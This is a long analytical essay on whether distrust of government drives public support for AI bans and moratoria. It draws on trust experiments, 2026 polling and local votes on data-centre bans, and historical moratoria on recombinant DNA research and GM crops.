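The Future of Life Institute's survey measured trust in sources of guidance on AI safety, but not trust in government. One in five adults said they trusted nobody for this guidance. This was more common among people very concerned about AI's long-term effects (30%) and people who had never used AI (35%). People who wanted advanced AI never developed, or developed only once it is safe, were the group most likely to trust nobody. Distrust and opposition to AI were therefore correlated, but distrust may not be the cause. People who dislike AI and don't use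 it have little reason to look for a guide they trust, so their attitude to AI could explain the correlation.

### Experiments that change trust itself

Correlations like this one can't establish whether trust is the cause. *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?* (Peyton 2020) tested this in three experiments that changed people's trust by randomly assigning them different information about political corruption. Because of the randomization, any later difference between the groups could be attributed to the information.

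The effect of trust is then the change in policy views divided by the change in trust. In a made-up example, if the information raised trust by 0.5 standard deviations and support for redistribution by 0.01, the estimated effect of one standard deviation of trust would be 0.02. This calculation assumes that the information affects policy views only through trust.

The information greatly increased trust but barely changed support for redistribution. The estimated effects on support were statistically indistinguishable from zero and similar to those in two placebo experiments. This is a serious problem for Hetherington's argument that Americans turned against social programmes because they stopped trusting the government.

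Devine ran four similar experiments in Britain between 2020 and 2022, with nearly 7,000 people in total. Some read an account by an anonymous scientist who had worked with the government and found it competent and honest. Others read a version in which the scientist found the opposite, and others read a placebo account of working in a bookshop. All participants then said how much they trusted the government and whether it should spend more on pensions, the health service and unemployment benefits.

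Reading about the government changed trust by about a third of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. The effect on spending preferences was at most a tenth of the gap between those voters, and too small to distinguish from zero.

Devine also tested the idea that trust matters mainly when a policy requires a sacrifice. In two of the experiments, half of the respondents were asked about higher spending "if increasing spending means higher taxes". Trust still made no detectable difference. Fairbrother and colleagues had found that costs mattered more to distrustful people, but they compared people who already differed in trust, while Devine changed respondents' trust experimentally.

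The Swiss part of Devine's study suggests why the two methods disagree. People who trusted the government were consistently more supportive of social spending, but changes in a person's trust made almost no difference to their views. Devine suggests that the correlation comes from long-lasting differences between people. If a survey found that distrustful people prefer AI bans, such differences could also explain that result.

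At least one experiment, by Kuziemko and colleagues in 2015, did change people's views on redistribution. The researchers asked Americans how far they agreed with various negative statements about government, and showed them a graph about the federal government's lack of transparency. Devine notes that the effect was fairly small and limited to transfers to the poor. It may also have come from criticising the government rather than from lower trust.

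These results make a large, immediate effect of trust on support for AI restrictions less plausible, but they do not rule one out. A short text may change how people answer a question about trust without changing their underlying trust, whereas a real scandal can last for months.

The experiments are less informative about which kind of restriction people prefer, because they measured how much government spending people wanted. Bellodi and colleagues' experiment on political promises came closer to testing such preferences, and in that experiment lower trust did not make people less willing to give politicians discretion.

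### Changing who regulates

Another way to test the claim is to leave people's trust as it is and vary who is in charge. Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment did this for AI by varying whether government authorities or technology firms wrote the rules. A better test would vary how reliable the AI regulator is, but researchers do not seem to have done this.

Polls that mention different regulators offer weaker evidence. In a survey of 2,036 Americans by the nonprofit Fathom, support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to give up some control. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) also reports that respondents trusted independent experts and nonprofits more than politicians or technology companies to set guardrails. The choice of regulator matters to people, but neither result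 shows that a less trusted regulator makes them want a ban instead.

The answers also depend on what the regulator is supposed to do. The polling company Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, and 43% chose the companies developing it, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. But the government did well when the question was about trust to judge whether a model is safe, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). These answers are compatible, because people can hold companies responsible for making their models safe and still trust the government to judge whether they are.

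In one question of the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters read that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, exists only by executive action, so a later administration could weaken or abolish it. They supported establishing the office in law by 64% to 17%. This may mean that voters want to strengthen a fragile regulator rather than do without one, but the poll can't show what effect the warning had because every voter saw it, and a ban was not among the answers.

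### Do people choose bans because they doubt enforcement?

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, people chose a ban over no rules, but some switched when they heard about guardrails. The poll does not show why some switched and others stayed with the ban. Perhaps those who stayed expected nobody to enforce the guardrails, but the institute did not ask whether people thought anyone would enforce either policy.

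A rough calculation shows how much doubt would matter if the explanation were right. Suppose that everyone in the poll took the guardrails at face value. Now suppose that a share *d* of voters, otherwise typical, come to believe that guardrails are no better than no regulation. They would answer as voters did when no regulation was the alternative, so support in the choice between the moratorium and guardrails would be:

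- moratorium: 21(1 − *d*) + 63*d* = 21 + 42*d*
- guardrails: 66(1 − *d*) + 17*d* = 66 − 49*d*

Guardrails and the moratorium on advanced AI would tie when *d* is about 0.49, so roughly half of voters would have to consider the guardrails worthless. For local data centres, the same calculation gives 38 + 19*d* for the ban and 47 − 26*d* for guardrails. These tie when *d* is 0.2, so a fifth of voters holding that view could be enough to change the result.

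The calculation assumes that people who distrust the government still expect a ban to be enforced. That is fairly reasonable for a local data centre, where a breach would be obvious, but much less so for advanced AI. A voter who thinks officials cannot enforce safety standards may well think they cannot enforce a moratorium either, which would fit Kulin and Johansson Sevä's results on climate policy.

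It is also unclear whether distrust of government makes people doubt enforcement. The Americans whom Bullock and colleagues surveyed had more faith in governments' power to regulate AI than in governments themselves. They may doubt the government's willingness to control AI companies rather than its ability to do so.

British polling suggests that people who suspect the government of favouring technology companies still want an AI regulator. According to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found that 84% feared the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest, while 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. If the same people answered both questions, at least 73% held both views. They may support the regulator because it would be independent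 of a government they do not trust, though some might have preferred a ban if that had been an option.

An experiment could test the explanation by giving people the same choice between a ban and an agency, but different evidence about enforcement. Participants would read that the agency has a good or bad record of catching violations and, varied separately, that the government has a good or bad record of enforcing bans. If a bad agency record made people favor the ban only when the government had a good record of enforcing bans, that would be good evidence for the explanation. If a bad agency record made people favor having no rules, distrust would be reducing demand for restriction instead.

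Varying the reason for distrust would also help. *Political Trust and Redistribution*, a Japanese experiment from June 2024, gave people separate information on whether politicians collude with business elites and whether the government wastes money. The difference could matter for AI because a citizen who expects collusion has a reason to deny officials discretion, while one who expects incompetence may doubt that officials could enforce anything.

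## Local bans on data centres

In many states a county board can refuse a data centre, though it cannot pause AI research or set up an agency to test models. These decisions are useful evidence because they are real choices rather than survey answers. But they are harder to interpret than a survey experiment, since residents can object to a huge industrial building for reasons unrelated to AI or trust in government.

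### From county pauses to state politics

Caltech researchers Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) reported in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* that more than 50 US counties had banned data centres by May 2026, including 12 in Michigan, 11 in North Carolina, and nine each in Ohio and Georgia. Almost all of these bans were short-term moratoria. Royalton, Vermont, has a five-year moratorium. The researchers also counted at least 88 cancelled data centre projects since 2021.

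The number has since grown. By November, *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) put it in the hundreds, though that figure may include towns as well as counties. Polco, a company that surveys residents for local governments, cites a tracker that recorded about four times as many local pauses in 2026 as in 2025. Polco describes many of them as a way to stop new applications while officials write rules, which makes those pauses a step towards regulation.

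Maine nearly adopted the first statewide restriction on data centres. Its legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on very large ones, but Governor Mills vetoed it in April 2026. She said she would have signed it with an exemption for a data centre planned at a former mill in the town of Jay, which had lost its main employer and had already approved the project. The moratorium would therefore have overruled a town that wanted a data centre. Support for local control aligns with support for a ban only where residents oppose data centres.

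New York and Texas have both paused permits for large data centres. On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott told Texas's environmental regulator to halt them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). He lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had blamed him for the speed of construction and campaigned for a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses. The federal moratorium proposed by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has not become law.

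Ohio held 21 of the 41 local votes on November 3. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans and four that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts. One community in Florida and one in California also approved outright bans, bringing the total to seven. Bonatesta counted five, presumably because the two journalists classified some measures differently. Several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote. Some votes elsewhere, including advisory questions in Illinois and New Jersey, had no legal force. Only voters in Harwood, North Dakota, decided against a restriction, rejecting an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres.

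Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local votes, but many of these measures reached the ballot only where opponents had organised, so other towns might vote differently. Statewide and national polls also found widespread opposition, however. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction, and in an NBC News exit poll 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

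### At which level people want a ban

Clark and colleagues surveyed 2,187 people through YouGov in March 2026 about national, state and county bans. Of the respondents, 35% supported a national ban, 20% opposed it and 45% were not sure. The researchers then asked those who did not support a national ban about a state ban, and those who supported neither about a county ban.

| Support for a ban | Share of all respondents | Added at this step |
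|---|---|---|
| National | 35% | 35 points |
| National or state | 46% | 11 points |
| National, state or county | 52% | 6 points |

Two thirds of the people who supported a ban at any level of government supported a national one. Only 17% of the sample supported a state or local ban but rejected or were unsure about a national one. This is some evidence against the idea that people support local bans mainly because they distrust the federal government, since such people should prefer a ban that doesn't involve it. The evidence is limited because supporters of a national ban were not asked whether they would rather have their state or county decide.

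The large share who were unsure suggests that many people had not thought about the question. Everyone in the survey was also asked about a data centre in their own county, and 32% supported it. About 10% of the sample supported both the local data centre and a ban at some level. Clark and colleagues think these respondents did not realise that a ban would stop the project.

Confusion probably explains some of these answers, but a person could also want the country to pause and still welcome a particular project, either afterwards or as an exception. Governor Mills took much the same position on Jay. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports on a survey of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies. In the survey, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centres, but only 34% would oppose a data centre near their home. At least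 15% therefore supported a moratorium without opposing a data centre nearby, which suggests that such views are common. These voters may see a moratorium as a way to get better terms from the industry.

### Opposition rose but demand for AI regulation did not

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about data centres and AI regulation twice in 2026. The first column of the table comes from its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) and the second from its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

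| | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Support them | 21% | 14% |
| Neither | 30% | 25% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Expect AI to affect the country negatively | 42% | 39% |

Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months. The other two attitudes changed by 3 points each, in opposite directions, and neither change was statistically significant.

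The three answers did not move together, as they should have if a single attitude, such as general hostility to AI, drove them all. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 49% to 61%. As a rough calculation, if hostility follows a bell curve and people give each answer when their hostility is above a fixed level for that question, average hostility would have to rise by about 0.3 standard deviations to produce this change. The same rise would increase the share saying the government does too little from 65% to about 75%, and the share expecting a negative effect on the country from 42% to about 54%. The actual figures were 68% and 39%, and the gap between 39% and 54% is much too large to be chance.

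The calculation assumes that all three answers are equally sensitive to hostility, which may be wrong. The regulation question also gives people who already thought the government did too little no way to say that they now feel more strongly. But these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A single underlying attitude could still explain who opposes data centres, even if it does not explain why opposition rose. A person who has distrusted technology companies for years might have had no opinion about data centres until a company proposed one nearby. The survey results show only that something other than a general change in opinion about AI happened between March and July.

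Growing concern about local harm is a simpler explanation than distrust for why support for bans grew while support for regulation stayed the same. A loss of faith in regulators would be expected to produce the same pattern, but people who come to expect noise and higher costs from a data centre can oppose it without losing trust in anyone. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) describes Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of people who thought data centres mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% to 49% between January and August. The share who thought them mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and for home energy costs from 38% to 50%.

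### Electricity, quality of life and attitudes to AI

Electricity is the usual explanation for the opposition. In the Caltech survey, more than 45% named electricity use as their biggest environmental concern, while 27% named water use and 5% named noise. The question covered only environmental concerns, so the results do not show how many people cared more about jobs, AI or the companies involved.

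A Harvard survey of 1,000 people in November 2025 compared reasons more directly by asking respondents whether they would support a large data centre in their area and how they thought it would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life. About two thirds expected one to raise local electricity prices. Yet Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that worries about quality of life were twice as important as electricity prices in explaining support.

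Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard professor who designed the survey, concludes that people judge data centres much as they judge other big industrial projects, by weighing benefits and burdens. Harvard's climate institute, the Salata Institute, acknowledges in *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* that "quality of life" can cover anything from traffic to whether a place feels comfortable. That vagueness weakens the conclusion, because someone who dislikes AI or distrusts the company building the data centre might well express that feeling by predicting a lower quality of life.

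Researchers disagree about how much attitudes to AI influence opposition to data centres. The Milltown survey found that views of data centres are closely tied to views of AI, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026). But the Annenberg survey found almost no relationship between using AI and opposing local data centres. The heaviest users were much less likely than people who had not used AI in the past month to expect AI to be bad for the country (29% compared with 54%), but almost as likely to oppose local data centres (60% compared with 64%).

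Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) describes a small experiment on whether mentioning AI affects opposition to data centres. In April 2026, the polling company told some registered voters that data centres power technologies such as AI, and told others that they are facilities that store and process data. Mentioning AI raised opposition to building them nationally from 51% to 55%, but opposition to building them in people's own communities was about 65% either way. Either AI is not the main local objection, or most people already associate data centres with it.

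### The Virginia experiment

The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia tested whether local opposition to data centres is an ordinary case of residents refusing a facility that benefits other people. It randomly assigned 809 American adults to consider either a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within 10 miles of their home. Each person saw only one facility and so judged it without comparing it with the others.

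People liked the warehouse most and the landfill least, and they preferred a nuclear power plant to a data centre. Only about 200 people were asked about each facility, but other polls found similar rankings. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 53% of adults in a Gallup poll would oppose a local nuclear plant, while seven in ten opposed a data centre. Public First, a consultancy, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, polled Americans on ten kinds of local development. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that data centres came last, with 26% in support and 46% opposed, compared with 44% and 23% for a warehouse.

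The Virginia researchers also asked respondents how much each facility would benefit them, their neighbourhood, town, state and country. Respondents expected data centres to bring the fewest local benefits of the four facilities, and data centres were the only one whose expected benefits increased with distance from home. When people wrote down their thoughts, a third of those considering a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favourably. Only 15% of those considering a data centre mentioned jobs, and a fifth of these were sceptical.

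Respondents then rated how opportunistic the company behind the facility was, for example whether it would break promises or hurt the community to get ahead. Data centre developers got the worst ratings and warehouse builders the best. The institute's summary attributes the opposition to distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) goes further, arguing that people who judge a data centre are really judging the AI industry. Maura Austin, one of the researchers, made a similar argument in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026).

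A lack of local benefits, such as jobs, explains the results at least as well as distrust does. The researchers randomised the facility but not people's trust, so the experiment can show that data centres provoke more opposition than warehouses but not that distrust is the reason. Cole writes that people see data centre builders as opportunistic because they do not bring local benefits. If so, the distrust results from the lack of benefits and may add little to the opposition. Warehouses also remind people of Amazon, itself a large technology company, yet people liked warehouses best. Jobs can explain that preference more easily than a general distrust of large technology companies can.

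Still, distrust and a lack of benefits could reinforce each other. Hetherington thinks trust matters most when people are asked to make sacrifices that mainly benefit others. Residents near a data centre bear the noise and the higher bills, while the benefits go mostly to the rest of the country, and most residents lose nothing by refusing the data centre. His theory therefore predicts that distrust will increase support for a local ban, although it predicts the opposite for a ban that would take AI tools away from people who use them.

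*What's in It for Me?*, a report by the centrist think tank Third Way, supports this interpretation. Most participants in its research were open to a data centre if they believed their community would get the promised benefits, but they did not trust large corporations or the government enough to believe this. People's stated reasons for objecting are weak evidence of the true cause, but this explanation can be tested. If distrust matters, a legally enforceable promise of jobs or lower bills should reduce opposition more than a company's unenforceable promise.

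### Secrecy and trust in local officials

Developers build many data centres in secrecy, according to Axios' *The data center fight is heating up. Here's how they work* (2026). In a column on local government, Barrett and Greene describe how developers use non-disclosure agreements, code names and shell companies, so residents read about a project in the newspaper before their elected officials can confirm who will use it.

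An official who has signed a non-disclosure agreement cannot answer basic questions from voters, so secrecy can turn distrust of a company into distrust of a town council. It also makes a moratorium attractive, because a pause gives residents time to find out what the council has agreed to. Caltech's *Data Centers and Community Priorities* (2026) describes the complaint that people have no say in decisions that directly affect them, and lists moratoria and transparency requirements among the responses. But nobody seems to have measured how much secrecy increases opposition, for instance by comparing similar projects with and without a non-disclosure agreement.

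Zencity, a company that measures public sentiment for local governments, found that only one in five residents trusted their local officials to provide accurate information about a proposed data centre, while 57% trusted independent environmental organisations. Zencity's adviser Lee Feldman says in Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026) that people still trust local government more than state or federal government, and trust civil servants slightly more than elected officials.

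Gallup's September survey showed that most adults trust their local government in general, but that trust may not extend to its handling of data centres. Federal officials are no better placed to reassure people. When the research company Escalent asked who was credible on data centres, federal agencies tied for last, while community and environmental organisations tied with independent energy experts for first.

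Meta plans to build a data centre in Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 people. It would cost $1 billion and use up to 1.4 gigawatts of power. In November, residents approved a ban on data centres and voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

### Bans require legal power

The number of bans in a state is a poor measure of how much its residents want them. Clark and colleagues found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but 12 of Michigan's 83 counties (about 14%) had banned data centres, compared with only one of Texas's 254 (0.4%).

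The likely reason is that Michigan law lets counties and townships decide how people may use land, while Texas counties have no general zoning power. A Texan who wants to stop a data centre outside a city often has no local authority to ask. That may be partly why the dispute in Texas reached the governor's race. By contrast, Florida passed a law in May 2026 preserving local governments' right to approve or refuse large data centres.

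Voters also need a way to get a question onto the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several attempts from that spring:

- In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data centre were not subject to a referendum.
- In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.
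- In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners also collected about 2,800 signatures, but needed about 5,000.
- In Frederick County, Maryland, campaigners submitted 21,029 valid signatures, well above the 15,611 they needed.

People in these places may have felt much the same about data centres, but the places would look very different in a count of successful ballot measures. A researcher who correlated trust in government with the number of bans in each state could easily end up measuring differences in planning law. A fairer comparison would include only places where a developer had proposed a data centre and residents had the power to refuse it.

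Legal powers also determine which kind of restriction people can choose. A county board can usually refuse or delay a building, but it cannot inspect AI models. So a resident who would prefer strong federal regulation of AI might vote for a local ban because it is the only choice available. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative came with guardrails that no town ballot could offer.

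When pollsters asked about both data centre bans and AI regulation, people often supported both. VanderHart (2026), in *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests*, reports that 66% of Oregon voters supported a temporary block on new AI data centres and 89% supported safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful AI models. At least 55% must have supported both, so most voters who wanted the block also supported more work for regulators, including officials of their own state.

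### What a local ban says about trust

Councils and voters can each impose local restrictions, and the two routes imply different things about trust. A council that adopts a six-month moratorium asks residents to trust it to write good rules in the meantime. Residents who support the council may distrust the developer or the federal government, but they must have some confidence in their local officials.

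A ban in a city charter, like the one voters approved in Edgewater, Florida, prevents future councils from making an exception. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, reduced their council's discretion in another way. In April 2026 they decided by 66% to 34% that the city needs voter approval before it creates a tax district for a project costing $10 million or more. This requirement resembles the firm commitments in Bellodi and colleagues' theory, except that voters keep the decision for themselves instead of extracting a promise. Voters have to trust each other and trust the city to obey the result, but they don't need much trust in the council's judgement.

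Requiring voter approval is also much less restrictive than a ban, because voters can approve a data centre. Some communities with the power to veto a nuclear waste site have accepted one.

Polls are mixed on whether the public prefers state or federal regulation of AI. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours strict regulation, summarises an Echelon Insights poll from May 2025 in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). According to its summary, 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI appropriately, and voters favoured the states over the federal government by more than three to one. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government.

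People can reasonably give both answers, since they may think that AI is a national problem and still doubt that the current Congress will deal with it properly. They may also want federal rules without wanting to lose state ones. Public Citizen cites a YouGov poll from November 2025 in which 57% opposed using a defence spending bill to block state AI regulation and 19% supported it. Even Trump voters opposed it, by 43% to 25%.

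Voters also seem to expect different things of each level of government on data centres. The *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026), from the environmental advocacy group Climate Power, reports that voters trust neither party on data centres or AI but see a bigger role for state and local government on data centres than on issues such as the price of gas. But when an affiliate of Change Research asked in August 2025 who should be responsible if energy demand exceeds what the grid can supply, 40% chose the federal government, 28% utility companies and 18% state governments.

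Some voters have tried to replace their regulators instead of bypassing them with a ban. In Georgia, the effect of data centres on electricity bills became a major issue in elections to the Public Service Commission, the five-member body that regulates utilities. Democrats won two seats from Republicans in 2025 and a third in November 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. Americans who distrust a federal agency may find a ban more appealing partly because they cannot vote out its head.

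## What earlier technology moratoria led to

Many of the towns that paused data centres in 2026 wanted time to write rules. Earlier halts on new technologies sometimes gave governments that time and sometimes just continued. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a halt of about six months in 1976 led to a committee that still oversees genetic research in the city. Swiss voters adopted a five-year moratorium on genetically modified (GM) crops in 2005, which has since been extended to the end of 2030. The European Union (EU) stopped approving GM crops for about six years. Nuclear waste disposal allows a different comparison, between towns that could refuse a site and a state that could not.

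These four cases are well known but not representative. Historians would have paid little attention to a halt that expired quietly and left no institution behind, so the cases can help show how a moratorium leads to lasting oversight, but not how often. Only the Swiss case has a survey that recorded both how people voted and whether they trusted the government.

### Cambridge: a halt that produced a regulator

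Recombinant DNA research combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974, many molecular biologists voluntarily put off experiments they thought might be hazardous. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued safety guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, the most secure.

Harvard was then planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of the dispute, reports that Harvard's notice of a public meeting about the plan did not mention recombinant DNA. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years, learned about the laboratory from a newspaper article and called public hearings.

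Cambridge Day (2026), a local news outlet, links the hostility to the Vietnam War and Watergate, which had reduced trust in institutions generally. But the hearings were mainly about whether to let scientists judge the safety of their own work. Robert Neer, who later chaired the city's oversight committee, recalls that residents took the biologists' voluntary pause as an admission of guilt.

The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, and The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that it later continued for another three months. Scheffler describes the moratorium as covering all recombinant DNA work. *Current Opinion* (1976), which the activist group Science for the People published within months of the vote, says it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The activists are probably right, because they were complaining that the other experiments could continue.

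The council also set up a review board. In an August letter to the councillors (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he had kept researchers off it. Scientists disagreed about the danger, so he thought it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He chose residents instead, including a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a former mayor.

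The board met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. It unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additional safeguards.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) passed by 9 votes to 0, although four councillors had opposed the moratorium. It created a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review every proposed experiment and inspect laboratories. Each institution's own safety committee had to include an outside member from the community. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The ordinance banned the most hazardous experiments and left the rest under agency regulation.

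This arrangement nearly disappeared. A 1978 ordinance accidentally repealed the rules, and in 1979 the committee's chair warned that it had lost too many members to function. The repeal became known in 1980 because of a letter from Biogen, a biotechnology company that wanted to open a laboratory in the city.

Biogen then helped to revive the rules. It could have gone elsewhere, but it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its executives valued that Cambridge had already fought over the research. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It objected only to annual permit reviews, which could have forced an expensive plant to close.

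In 1981, the council voted 8–1 to extend the rules to large-scale commercial work. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that companies had to help pay for the enforcement staff. Councillor Saundra Graham argued that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves."

Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried to open a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which had never regulated recombinant DNA. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and the city refused a permit and seemed ready to consider a complete ban. The company went to Boston instead, where it met more opposition, and then moved to Cambridge in 1982. Somerville residents had fears similar to those in Cambridge five years earlier, but their city had no committee or procedure to deal with them.

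Scheffler counts ninety local regulations in the Boston area by 2024. Many followed the Cambridge model, which the industry's association promoted. Banks began asking the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had been through the approval process before lending to it. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance unexpectedly helped keep the industry in the city. Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of these companies anyway, so the ordinance was at most one of the reasons.

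The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a revised version of the ordinance, still places a blanket ban on work at the highest level of containment. It also requires annual permits, which Biogen had resisted, but the city can normally refuse to renew a permit only after a hearing and a finding that the company materially broke the rules.

Nobody seems to have polled residents about their trust in the committee, so the evidence is indirect. When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no citizens came to the hearings to object. In *Local Public Health and Biosafety in the Life Sciences sector*, Lipson (2023) says that residents "feel protected by the process" and that recent disputes have been about nuisance and housing instead. However, Lipson chairs the committee and is unlikely to be neutral about its reputation.

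Money probably mattered as well. Cambridge had lost much of its manufacturing, and a 1980 state law had limited property taxes. Before a public hearing in 1982, Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him but wanted the company in the city for its jobs and tax revenue. What looks like trust in the committee may therefore partly reflect that Cambridge had more to gain.

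### The European Union: a halt without agreement on how to end it

Much of the European distrust that affected GM crops came from problems with other products. Pew Charitable Trusts describes how a series of unrelated food scares, including mad cow disease, shook public confidence in food safety. A commentary in Times Higher Education adds the scandals over HIV-contaminated blood and dioxin in food, and argues that in each case politicians wrongly said there was no danger. By the time they had to vouch for GM crops, the public had little trust in their assurances.

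The EU approved no new GM crops or foods between 1998 and 2004. *Chronology*, a Canadian government timeline, records that ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared in June 1999 that they would suspend authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Six other governments called for a "thoroughly precautionary approach". Ministers brought about the halt by declining to approve products, and European voters had no direct say in it.

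The conditions for ending the halt were not fixed. In December 2000, the EU agreed on a new law on how to approve GM products. But GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001* (2000), a reposted news report, says that national governments wanted further legislation before they would consider lifting the halt. The same governments set the conditions and decided whether they had been met, so little stopped them from adding more.

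Europe's GM moratorium ended on May 19, 2004, when the European Commission approved a pest-resistant sweetcorn, even though governments still disagreed. Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends* reports that the Commission made the decision after a regulatory committee and then the Council of Ministers failed to reach one. Debates about later products also kept ending in deadlock, according to a chronology on Enviweb.

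In 2002, during the halt, the EU founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks but leaves the decision to permit a product to the Commission and national governments. EFSA still has this role, so a lasting expert body did follow the moratorium, but the moratorium probably did not cause its creation. The food scandals had already given governments a strong reason to create such a body, and in their 1999 declaration the ministers had asked for labelling and traceability rather than a new agency.

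EFSA did not settle the argument over GM crops either. GMWatch's *EU food agency under fire* (2008) reproduces a Reuters report that the Commission had postponed a decision on two types of maize and a potato and asked EFSA for more analysis. The environment commissioner had wanted to reject the maize. Even a competent, independent agency can have little influence if the politicians above it do not want to act on its advice.

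A comparison with the United States makes it harder to attribute the halt to low trust. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* cites research from the 1980s that found Americans less trusting of officials and more sceptical about new technology than Europeans. Yet it was the EU that stopped approving GM crops. Perhaps a sudden loss of trust matters more than a low level of it, or trust in food regulators matters more than trust in officials generally. Surveys of individuals would help to test these explanations, but the British data on GM food suggest that people distrusted the regulators partly because they disliked the food.

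### Switzerland: voters choose a moratorium over an approval process

Of these cases, the Swiss vote came closest to a direct choice between a moratorium and agency regulation. A gene technology law had been in force since 2004, and anyone who wanted to plant a GM crop already had to go through a long, strict approval procedure. Environmental groups, consumer groups and farmers still proposed a five-year ban. The government and parliament opposed it as unnecessary because nobody had yet grown a GM crop commercially in Switzerland. But the lower house was tied, and its president had to cast the deciding vote.

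On November 27, 2005, 55.7% of voters and every canton approved the moratorium. It was only the fifteenth popular initiative to pass in Swiss history.

In a survey after the vote, Hirter and Linder (2005, *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005*) found that trust in the government had no significant effect on how people voted. If distrust of government leads people to prefer a moratorium to a regulator, distrustful voters should have been more likely to vote yes. Trusting voters could rely on the approval procedure and follow the government's recommendation, which were both reasons to vote no.

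Voters' views on the state's role in the economy had the largest effect. Among those who favoured state intervention, 70% supported the moratorium, compared with 43% of those who favoured free competition. Political ideology was almost as important, with support at 81% among voters on the far left and 44% among those on the right. The moratorium appealed to people who wanted more restriction in general.

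The survey covered only about 600 people who had voted, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. Official results show support was about 11 points higher in French-speaking than in German-speaking Switzerland, but the survey was too small for a difference of that size to be statistically significant. The survey makes a large effect of trust unlikely but cannot rule out a gap of several points.

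Many voters also misunderstood the proposal. Hirter and Linder report that 68% thought they were voting on a general ban on gene technology, when the initiative covered only Swiss farming. Menzi (2010), in *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten*, notes that 13% of those who voted no had meant to reject gene technology and should have voted yes. If they had, support would have been about 61%, assuming that nobody who voted yes made the opposite mistake.

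About three quarters of yes voters gave opposition to gene technology as their main reason. Many of them wanted to wait until researchers understood the effects better, but did not reject the technology in principle. Someone can prefer a moratorium to a ban for that reason without distrusting the government.

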